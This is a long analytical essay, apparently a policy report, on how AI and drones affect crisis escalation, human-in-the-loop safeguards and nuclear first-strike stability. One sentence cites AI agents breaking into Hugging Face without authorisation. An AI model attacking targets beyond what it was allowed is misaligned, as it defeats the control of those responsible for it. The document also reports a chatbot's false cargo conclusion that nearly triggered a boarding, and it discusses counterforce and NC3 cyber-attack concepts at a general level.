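In *Wargame of Drones*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) had national security professionals play crises that were alike except that some players lost a drone and others lost an aircraft with people aboard. Those who lost a drone generally chose milder responses, and Lin-Greenberg found support for the same pattern in surveys. Because he varied only the aircraft, his games are better evidence of cause and effect than RAND's.

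Lin-Greenberg's drones had remote pilots, however. A person decided where each one flew and could explain afterwards what it had been doing. If an autonomous aircraft crossed a border by mistake, its owner might not know why, and the rival might not believe it was a mistake. Players might also have reacted differently if the aircraft had killed somebody first. The result therefore supports the claim that losing an uncrewed aircraft is easier to tolerate, but provides little evidence about what happens when software decides to shoot.

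### More flights, milder reactions

A leader who expects a mild reaction to losing a drone may send more drones to dangerous places. A rival may also be readier to shoot them down. Both effects would increase the number of incidents, though each one would be less likely to lead to retaliation.

Suppose a state sends crewed aircraft on 10 risky flights a year. Its rival brings down 2 per cent of them, and the state retaliates after 30 per cent of those losses. On average, it retaliates 0.06 times a year, or about once every 17 years. Now suppose the state switches to drones, makes 50 flights a year and loses 5 per cent of them, but retaliates after only 5 per cent of losses. It now retaliates 0.125 times a year, or once every eight years. Retaliation becomes more frequent because the number of losses rises more than twelvefold, while the chance of retaliation after each loss falls only sixfold.

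These numbers are hypothetical, and different ones would favour drones. But they show why Lin-Greenberg's result is not enough to conclude that drones make a rivalry safer. His players' milder responses came after a loss, and the total risk also depends on how often losses occur.

### Collisions and border crossings

On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea and dumped fuel on it. One of them then hit its propeller, and the remote crew had to bring the drone down in the water. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. The United States protested, published the drone's video and continued its surveillance flights. This response, like Trump's decision in 2019 not to bomb Iran over a lost drone, fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that losing a drone leads to less escalation than losing a crewed aircraft.

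But governments also tend to hold back when an incident involves people. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and Beijing held the 24 Americans for 11 days after their emergency landing. This caused a much more serious diplomatic crisis than the loss of the Reaper, but neither side used force. Some of the restraint in 2023 therefore probably came from nuclear powers' general caution.

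The evidence that drones encourage risk-taking is more circumstantial. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO fighters shot some of them down. Moscow denied that it had meant to attack Poland. If it did send the drones deliberately, it was able to test the alliance's defences at little risk to its own people, and it would hardly have sent 20 crewed bombers to do the same. But having people aboard does not always protect an aircraft from reckless pilots. In September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a crewed British surveillance plane over the Black Sea, which Russia blamed on a malfunction.

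The absence of casualties seems to calm leaders, but a drone guarantees this only for the side that launches it. In January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Five days later, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The largest test so far involved India and Pakistan, two nuclear-armed neighbours. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025, India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft. India later admitted losing some but did not say how many.

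Over the next two days both countries relied heavily on drones. India sent Israeli-made Harops and other weapons against Pakistani air defences, including around Lahore. It said it was responding in kind to Pakistani drones and missiles from the night before, which Pakistan denied sending. India counted 300 to 400 Pakistani drones at 36 places on the night of 8 May. On 10 May India fired missiles at air bases deep inside Pakistan, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases. The two governments agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon.

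Drones may have limited the damage by giving each government a way to hit back without sending pilots over the border, where the other side might capture or kill them. Alternatively, drones may have kept the fighting going and spread it to dozens of places, so that there was a new attack to answer each morning. India cited Pakistani attacks with drones and other weapons when it explained its strikes on the air bases.

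The previous crisis, in February 2019, is a rough comparison. India bombed a target in Pakistan. Pakistan responded the next day, shot down an Indian plane and captured its pilot. It released him two days later and the crisis subsided. Drones played little part, and the fighting was much shorter and less extensive than in 2025. But in 2025 the original attack had mostly killed tourists, and India's government had promised its voters a harder response than in 2019, so a longer fight was likely with or without drones.

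The 2025 crisis also provides little evidence about autonomy. A Harop can search an area for radar signals by itself, but an operator can watch through its camera and call off the attack. Neither government has published how its drones chose their targets. The crisis shows that two nuclear powers can fire hundreds of uncrewed weapons at each other without using nuclear ones, though one case cannot establish how safe that is. It is still unclear what would have happened if software had been deciding when to fire.

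### Which routes to escalation have support

Of the four ways AI might make a crisis escalate, false or misread information has the most evidence behind it. Language models change their advice when someone repeats a question, they misread opponents in Payne's games, and a false AI-generated report has already contributed to one dangerous episode between the United States and China. But nobody has measured how often such mistakes would make a crisis escalate, and officers who know a model is unreliable may ignore it.

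The argument that delegating authority to AI is dangerous is plausible but has less evidence behind it. RAND's single game produced an unwanted attack, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that real software can attack a target nobody authorised. Payne's accidents add little because he programmed them. The finding that automation makes threats more credible also points to an incentive to automate, which critics of autonomous weapons often overlook.

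The claim that AI makes escalation more likely by shortening decision time still rests mostly on argument. Missiles and software can act faster than people, but none of these experiments gave leaders less time and measured how their choices changed. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, however, the former US official Chris McGuire says that AI will be "hugely beneficial" to early warning and detection, provided that the president still decides on nuclear use. Earlier detection would give a president more time, but whether that helps him decide depends on whether his advisers spend the extra minutes checking the warning or preparing more options for a response.

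These studies provide little evidence about threats to retaliatory forces, because that danger depends on what sensors and weapons can find and destroy. The benchmark includes a scenario in which China destroys half of America's arsenal, but it shows how models respond, not whether China could carry out such an attack.

This evidence makes a better case for restricting weapons that fire without approval and language models that give nuclear advice than for restricting all drones. It gives people who want their country to have an advantage in military AI little reason to rush either into service, since the calming effect that Lin-Greenberg found came from remotely piloted drones. A more direct test would have officers play the same crisis with and without a model's advice, and vary how long they have to decide. The Pentagon could run it in the exercises it already plans for its autonomous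 systems and share the results with Beijing without revealing how any weapon works.

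## Does a human in the loop prevent mistakes?

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. People were involved at every stage, and they passed the mistake on several times before anyone caught it. Most proposed limits on military AI depend on keeping a person involved in decisions, often called a "human in the loop".

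### How a chatbot's mistake reached a boarding party

The story comes from CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, who relied on unnamed sources. Four people told them that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two of the four described armed personnel preparing to board and the other two described aircraft in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Ynetnews gives a fuller summary of CNN's reporting, from which the sequence was roughly this:

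1. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command put this into a chatbot. The system combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.
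4. The report circulated through the military, and commanders began preparing to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely. They learned that a chatbot had helped produce it and that the cargo was not what it claimed, and they stopped.

The third step probably did the most damage, because the analyst's second use of AI made a guess look like checked intelligence. Officers may well doubt a chatbot's answer on a screen, but they are used to relying on reports in the standard format, which suggests that an analyst has already weighed the evidence.

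A person stopped the operation by examining the evidence behind the report, but no public account explains what prompted them to look. The military may always check such reports before a boarding, in which case its safeguard worked, though very late, or one officer may have happened to be suspicious, which would be luck. The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst with the discovery, while other accounts credit officials. CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

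The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. A Defense Department official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not discuss specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". That statement neither confirms nor denies the story, and it is hard to reconcile with officials telling CNN that the military has no single set of rules for checking AI-produced information. One source said similar errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*.

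One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", which may be too strong. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, until inspectors in Saudi Arabia searched it and found none. China was furious but did not fight. But the Americans in 1993 waited for an inspection China had agreed to, whereas in 2026 they were about to put armed men on board. The Yinhe affair also shows that intelligence officers can be wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo without using AI.

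### What Stanislav Petrov knew

The best-known case of a person stopping a machine's mistake is the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. Early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had to decide whether the alarm was real, and after about five minutes he concluded that it was false. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

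Petrov doubted the warning because he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and he knew the satellite system was new and had faults. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) says that he decided not to report the warning to his superiors, but in interviews Petrov said that he telephoned them and called it a false alarm. He did not control any missiles, and his superiors might also have waited for the radars, so nobody can be sure that he prevented a war.

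| | Soviet warning centre, 1983 | Chinese ship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | Sunlight that sensors took for missile exhaust | A chatbot's wrong conclusion about cargo |
| Time to check | Minutes | Unknown, but long enough to write and circulate a report and launch aircraft |
| Did the officers know a machine had reached the conclusion? | Yes, from the start | Apparently not until just before the operation |
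| Evidence to check it against | Ground radar, the small size of the attack | The manifest and the intercepted signals |

The officers in 2026 probably had more time than Petrov to check the information they received, but less reason to do so. Petrov knew which machine had raised the alarm and how it might fail, while the officers were reading a document that looked like any other.

A label stating which conclusions came from AI would have taken little effort and might have prompted an earlier check. But it would not work for long on its own. The Pentagon has said more than 1.3 million of its people have used GenAI.mil, according to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*. If most reports soon carry such a label, officers will stop noticing it.

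### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Participants in experiments have tended to be less sceptical than Petrov. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer that alerted them to problems and some without. When the computer failed to flag a problem, students with the computer noticed 59 per cent of the events, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the instruments. When the computer recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the instruments showed that it was wrong and the researchers had told them that the instruments were always right. In related research, airline pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

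A follow-up study by Skitka and colleagues in 2000 found that two-person crews made these errors as often as people working alone, which suggests that adding a second person does not solve the problem. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it did not help them notice problems that the computer had missed.

The best-known study about national security is by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), who surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified military aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. The participants were members of the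 public, so the result may not apply to trained officers, but it suggests that a short introductory course could make new users more trusting.

Officers have also wrongly trusted an automated system in combat. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. A British inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The Tornado's identification signal had also failed, so the crew lacked information that might have changed their minds.

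Defense One (2026) describes two newer studies that used language models. In the first, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and the option of asking a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give some wrong answers. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than among people with no chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Time pressure did not by itself cause people to accept wrong answers, and paying them for correct answers did not eliminate the problem.

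In the second, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted what the person already believed. People who received unbiased examples found the rule about five times as often. A chatbot could similarly reinforce an analyst's existing suspicion of a ship. The Soviet Union had a comparable problem in 1983 with VRYAN, a computer program for estimating the risk of an American first strike. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe, Soviet officials gave it selected data that mostly confirmed their fears, which contributed to their alarm over a NATO exercise that November.

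Neither puzzle study tested soldiers, who may be more careful when lives are at stake. But AI may also become harder to supervise as it improves. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. If officers missed false reports at the same rates, they would miss 35 mistakes in every 1,000 reports from a poor system that was wrong half the time, and 3 from a good system that was wrong 1 per cent of the time. The better system would still be safer overall, but officers would catch a smaller share of its mistakes and would have learned to trust it.

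### Checking against the same bad information

Adding more reviewers helps less than it seems to if all of them read the same document. If 1,000 false reports each went to three officers, and each officer independently caught half of the errors, only 125 reports would get through. But if the errors in 600 of the reports were invisible without the original evidence, all 600 would get through, along with 50 of the other 400. One officer who examined the original evidence and caught 80 per cent of the errors would let through only 200.

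Early in the war, an American strike on an Iranian elementary school killed more than 150 people. CNN's Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that AI tools had helped American forces find potential targets by sorting through satellite and signals data. Critics quickly blamed AI, but Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. According to Air Force Times, sources briefed on preliminary findings said that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. An officer who checked the coordinates against the same intelligence would have approved them, whether or not software had picked the target.

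Speed may have made a better check less likely. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many officers were working at once, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target. Software can also produce more targets without adding people who know how to check them. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. But he also called targeting a moribund career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

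### Why a government might remove the human

People also introduce mistakes. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. A government might reasonably conclude that some defensive systems work better with less human involvement.

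For nuclear weapons the usual motive is the fear that an attack will kill the leadership before it can retaliate. Perimeter, the Soviet answer to that fear, often called "Dead Hand", entered service in 1985. Once the leadership had switched it on in a crisis, it would work in this order:

1. Sensors looked for the light, shaking and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and for radiation.
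2. If they detected an explosion, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
3. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker.
4. If those officers decided to retaliate, they would launch special rockets that broadcast the firing order to the remaining missiles.

Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter without the officers in the bunker and rejected it. Perimeter may have made an early launch less likely, because a leader who was sure of retaliation did not have to act on a doubtful warning. But the officers would have had almost no outside information when deciding whether to launch, so it is hard to say how much protection they offered. A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system still existed.

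Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that new weapons leave so little time to respond that the United States may need an automated nuclear response based on AI. Few scholars agree with them.

A government may also automate its threats to frighten a rival, much as the players in RAND's wargame showed resolve by giving their systems more autonomy. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear power would probably be suicidal, so the rival may doubt that any leader would do it. The rival may find the threat more believable if a computer would carry it out without waiting for a leader to decide. Thomas Schelling compared this kind of contest to a game of chicken in which one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window so that the other has to swerve.

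Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments. In September 2023 they asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Participants read two versions of the scenario. In the first, Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In the second, he explicitly threatened a nuclear attack on Britain and other European countries. About half the participants read that Putin would make the final decision to launch, and the others read that an AI system would launch automatically.

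The automated threat raised participants' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points compared with the threat that left the decision to Putin. Twenty per cent of participants strongly opposed defying him when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. In this experiment, automation made Putin's threat more credible without significantly increasing fear of Russia or support for military spending.

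The wording of the first study favoured this result, because participants read explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would decide. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second study of about 1,060 British adults in February 2024. They used the milder wording again that October with 117 members of parliament, who read both versions of the threat. All three studies gave some support to the idea that automation makes threats more credible or effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence somewhat inconsistent. Members of the public also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely. The members of parliament did not, although a small difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 117.

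A real leader would find it harder to make a threat credible by automating it. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, but a real rival could not easily tell whether Putin had given up control or kept a hidden override. Perimeter did not make Soviet threats more credible during the Cold War because Moscow kept it secret. Still, the experiments weaken the objection that a pledge on human control forbids something no government would want, because they suggest that a leader might gain from automating his threats. If two rivals did so at the same time, neither could back down.

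### What a useful pledge would require

Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but clearly insufficient. In reports for the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and Russia both promised that humans would be involved in nuclear decisions. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in March that AI was now "integral" to its mission. To be meaningful, a pledge would have to specify what the people working with these systems must be able to do.

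Human reviewers need enough time, and how much should depend on what a delay would risk. A Patriot crew facing an incoming missile cannot wait an hour. American forces could have followed the Chinese ship for another day and boarded it later if the evidence held up. A freighter travelling at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in that time. Unless under attack, Washington and Beijing could each promise to wait a fixed review period before using force against the other's ships or aircraft based on AI-assisted intelligence. A ship carrying real weapons parts might reach port in the meantime, so the period would have to be short.

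That time would be wasted without independent information. An officer who did not write the report should have to examine the original evidence, and the report should identify which conclusions came from AI. Kimball wants nuclear warning software physically disconnected from launch authority. He would also bar AI from choosing nuclear targets or drawing up responses during a war. The second rule addresses a problem that an ordinary pledge misses, which is that a president who has ten minutes to pick from a list can reject every option but can't easily tell what the software left out.

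Officers also need to be able to reject a recommendation without ruining their careers. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly during the alarm. An officer who wrongly halts a boarding will have to explain himself, whereas one who trusted a standard report has an excuse. The rule should therefore let a reviewing officer stop an operation because the evidence is weak, without having to prove that the report is false. Commanders should also record how often officers do this. Officers who approve thousands of recommendations and never reject one have stopped checking, unless the software is remarkably good.

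Training exercises can test whether officers catch an AI's mistakes. Airport security agencies project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to keep their staff alert and to measure how many they catch. Military commanders could put false AI-written reports into exercises and set a minimum share that officers must detect. Skitka's experiments suggest that this would work better against bad recommendations than against threats the software fails to mention, so warning centres would still need people who watch the sensors directly.

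All these rules slow decisions down, and a government will accept a delay in a nuclear crisis only if it thinks its forces would survive an attack in the meantime. A president who trusts his submarines to survive can treat a doubtful warning as Petrov did and wait for better evidence. If he believes the enemy has found them, he may think that following a rule to wait would mean losing them.

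## Could AI give one side a winning first strike?

If a lead in AI let one nuclear power destroy a rival's weapons before the rival could fire them, the lead would be worth racing for. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a decisive strategic advantage, one that lets its holder take control over others. The rival would have good reason to build more weapons and keep them ready to fire. If retaliatory forces can survive any attack AI makes possible, both governments can accept limits on military AI at much less risk.

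Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that deterrence will probably survive advanced AI. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s. Winter-Levy and Lalwani described three ways such a strike could work in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The attacker could destroy all the enemy's nuclear weapons (a "splendid first strike"), disable the command, control and communications systems (NC3) that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles that survive. It would probably try all three together.

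### Why silos no longer protect missiles well

The best-known warning about retaliatory forces predates today's AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces instead of its cities. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. At the 2017 rate, aiming three warheads at each of 200 silos would leave an average of 0.2 silos intact, if each warhead succeeded or failed independently.

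Accurate warheads can also be smaller and explode high enough to avoid most fallout. Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88* that this could make a first strike more attractive in a crisis, because fewer civilians would die.

Better guidance caused this change, with little help from AI. A state that relies on silos can still fire its missiles before the attack lands, but its leaders would have only minutes to decide. The alternative is to hide its weapons, and AI threatens concealment more than any other protection.

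### Finding mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. Radar satellites can look for them at night and through cloud. Software can then compare the radar images with photographs and intercepted signals, and direct other sensors to anything suspicious. Winter-Levy sees this work as well suited to AI, since the United States probably collects more data than its analysts can read. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives developers pictures to train the software on.

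The truck is hard to hit because it keeps moving. If it travels at speed v for a time t after the last sighting, it could be anywhere within a circle of radius vt. If one warhead destroys launchers within a radius r, the attacker needs at least (vt/r)² warheads to cover the circle. At 40 kilometres an hour, a truck last seen 30 minutes before impact could be 20 kilometres away. With a destructive radius of 3 kilometres, the attacker would need at least 45 warheads to cover that area, compared with at least two if the last sighting was five minutes before impact. Roads would narrow the search in both cases. Doubling the truck's speed quadruples the number of warheads needed, so driving faster is an easy countermeasure.

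The attacker must therefore track mobile launchers almost continuously. In *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald (2021) simulated tracking them with radar satellites and found that this would require 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. The United States could afford that over a decade. Countermeasures are a bigger obstacle than cost, because many are cheap or already available. MacDonald concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles much less survivable.

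A defender can hang netting over roads or build decoys. Suppose it has 100 mobile launchers and 900 decoys, and an attacker's software classifies 95 per cent of each correctly. An attacker who trusts the software would strike 45 decoys and ignore five real launchers. Better software would reduce both errors, but the defender can keep changing the decoys, and the attacker can't check the results without the defender's help. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis has also questioned whether so much satellite data can reach the right people reliably and in time, according to Inside Science.

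In a war, the defender could attack the satellites. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) notes that modern targeting depends on satellites and that China, like the Soviet Union before it, is developing ways to threaten them. But blinding an enemy's satellites in a crisis could start the war that the launchers are supposed to prevent.

Geography also makes small nuclear powers more vulnerable to this technology than Russia or China. Lieber and Press showed how sensors could cover North Korea's roads, but Ludvik notes that they acknowledge the result does not apply directly to countries as large as Russia and China.

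### One hundred launchers

Suppose a state attacks 100 mobile launchers and has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, 10 survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.003 per cent. At 99 per cent per launcher, one survives on average, and the chance of destroying them all is still about 37 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need about a 99.9 per cent chance against each.

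The outcomes may not be independent, though. If the attacker uses the same radar and software to find every launcher, one unexpected flaw could spoil the whole attack.

| How the attack works | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| Each launcher destroyed independently, 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| Each launcher destroyed independently, 99% | 1 | 37% |
| One tracking method, with a 90% chance of working everywhere and a 10% chance of failing everywhere | 10 | 90% |
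| The same method, but when it works each launcher still has a 1% chance of escaping | 10.9 | 33% |

Correlation greatly improves the chance of a perfect strike. An average of 10 launchers survive in both the first and third rows, but the third gives a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers and a 10 per cent chance that they all survive and fire back. Improving the aim of individual weapons would not reduce that 10 per cent risk, because it comes from the tracking method.

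A leader could not know that the figure was really 90 per cent, because he could not rehearse the attack. He might still believe it because of automation bias, especially if the system had found every launcher in exercises.

This gives the defender a reason to keep several kinds of forces. If an attacker needed separate methods against launchers, submarines and silos, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, all three would work only 73 per cent of the time.

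### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the sea distorts it. Modern submarines are also so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites used to look for the slight wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface.

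Pimpale would add satellites that fire laser pulses into the sea. He says certain wavelengths can detect submarines, even stationary ones, within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. This looks optimistic for a satellite. If clear ocean water removed only 3 per cent of the light per metre, about five millionths of a pulse would survive the 400-metre round trip, before counting the light that scatters away from the satellite. Software can pull a weak signal out of noise, but only from the light that reaches the satellite.

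Pimpale accepts that satellites would provide only occasional sightings and that underwater drones would have to do the continuous tracking. If each drone could hear a quiet submarine 5 kilometres away, covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take more than 125,000 drones. It would be cheaper to wait outside a port or at a narrow passage and follow each submarine as it leaves. The United States did this well in parts of the Cold War. Lieber and Press say that at times it trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine, while Winter-Levy, citing work by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, says the US advantage never amounted to a splendid first strike capability.

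Russia and China now generally keep these submarines near home, where their ships and sensors can look for anything following them. They can also mislead trackers by playing submarine recordings underwater. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick that expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Secrecy makes any forecast uncertain, and Ludvik raises the same problem with Lieber and Press, whose evidence on submarines comes from the Cold War. But an attacker has very little room for error, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Britain would have the most to lose from a breakthrough in tracking, since all its nuclear weapons are on submarines.

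### Shooting down the missiles that survive

Missile defence could make an imperfect first strike look better. Suppose the attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each of the 100 launchers, and its defences then stop 80 per cent of the surviving missiles. Assuming one missile per launcher, an average of two get through instead of 10, and the chance that none get through rises from 0.003 per cent to about 13 per cent.

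Stopping 80 per cent would be very hard. In space, with no air to slow it, a light decoy balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. AI might learn to tell them apart, but it would need examples of the enemy's decoys, and the enemy can hide them or stage misleading tests.

Interceptors in orbit could avoid this problem by hitting missiles while their engines are still burning, before they release decoys. Trump's Golden Dome programme includes such interceptors. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), another study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Aaron Stein, Jeffrey Lewis and Sam Lair modelled how many the programme would need. Most interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, and Stein and colleagues identify the target missile's burn time as a key factor in the system's size and cost.

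A rough calculation shows why. An interceptor that flies at 6 kilometres a second and has 90 seconds to reach its target can cover a radius of about 540 kilometres. If interceptors were spread evenly around the world, about 560 would have to be in orbit to keep one in range. If AI saved 30 seconds in detecting the launch and deciding to fire, the number would fall to about 310. Stopping 100 missiles launched together from one area would still take about 31,000 interceptors, even if none missed. A rival could also cancel the gain by building rockets that burn for 30 seconds less. The American Physical Society's more detailed estimate in 2025 was that stopping 10 North Korean solid-fuel missiles would take about 16,000 interceptors.

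A rival could also go around the defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean without entering space.

### Disrupting the order to retaliate

Winter-Levy considers cyber attacks on NC3 both the most plausible way AI could matter and the hardest to assess. AI systems are getting better at finding flaws in software. Pimpale points to Mythos, an Anthropic model, and thinks such a system could delay or confuse a rival's warning network, though he doubts it could take one over outright.

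The attacker would lack data about the target. It could not test its malware on the rival's real NC3 without seeming to start a nuclear war, and a simulation would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret network. The attacker would probably need access to that network for months or years, and defenders might find the intruder at any time. States can protect themselves by running separate networks with different software and radio frequencies, and by using AI to look for their own weaknesses. Some command bunkers are also about 700 metres underground.

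Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for use if Britain has been destroyed, and Russia has Perimeter, a backup system for ordering a launch. A cyber attack would therefore be more useful for delaying retaliation while other weapons were on their way. A few lost minutes could be fatal to a state that relied on firing its silo missiles on warning, but would matter far less to one with submarines that could wait for weeks.

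### Would AI make a first strike affordable?

Pimpale accepts that a disarming strike is very difficult today but thinks the main obstacle is cost. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI took over most of the engineering and cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, stopping a missile would become cheaper than building one.

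He supports this with the accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent, and he expects AI to do much of both. Production makes up the other 31 to 51 per cent, so even if AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. To reach his tenfold reduction, production would also have to become 68 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale argues that production includes office work too, and that parts such as satellite navigation sensors cost far more than their materials. Both points are fair, but a tenfold cut without better robots still seems unlikely.

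His example also understates the problem for interceptors in orbit. At the American Physical Society's ratio of about 1,600 interceptors per missile, a defender paying $100,000 for each interceptor would spend about $160 million for every extra missile launched at the same time. A real long-range missile costs far more than $1 million, so the gap in cost would be smaller than these figures suggest, but the advantage would not clearly shift to the defence.

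Timing may matter more than cost. Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than rivals can adapt. Rivals would see thousands of new interceptors or ocean sensors and could respond, but they might not know if the United States found a better way to analyse data it already had. This is probably the strongest reason to worry about a sudden lead, and it means a rival can never be sure that the other side has not already gained one.

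### How many survivors are enough?

Part of the disagreement is about what would count as winning. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal achieves little, because the remaining tenth could still devastate the attacker. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, think there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and that being able to reduce the damage makes American threats more believable.

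If the argument for damage limitation is right, AI can be valuable without being perfect, and the exact result of the launcher calculation matters much less. But rivals can draw the same conclusion. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that a state worried about its second strike may diversify its forces or decide to launch on warning. It might also give local commanders authority to fire. Each of these steps would make retaliation more certain, but also make an accident more likely.

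The historical record supports the view that deterrence will last. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, and Ludvik finds no crisis in which a great power carried out a disarming strike against a small nuclear arsenal. Lieber and Press have warned of the end of mutual deterrence since 2006 and repeated the claim 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. The absence of such an attack does not refute them, because their claim is about what technology allows, not what leaders will choose. On the technical evidence, an AI lead is unlikely to give the United States a dependable first strike against Russia or China soon. It could still frighten both countries into dangerous preparations, and North Korea has more reason than either to be afraid.

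*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that states confident in their second strike are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. If so, every nuclear power, even one that is ahead, has an interest in its rivals feeling secure.

### Protecting retaliatory forces

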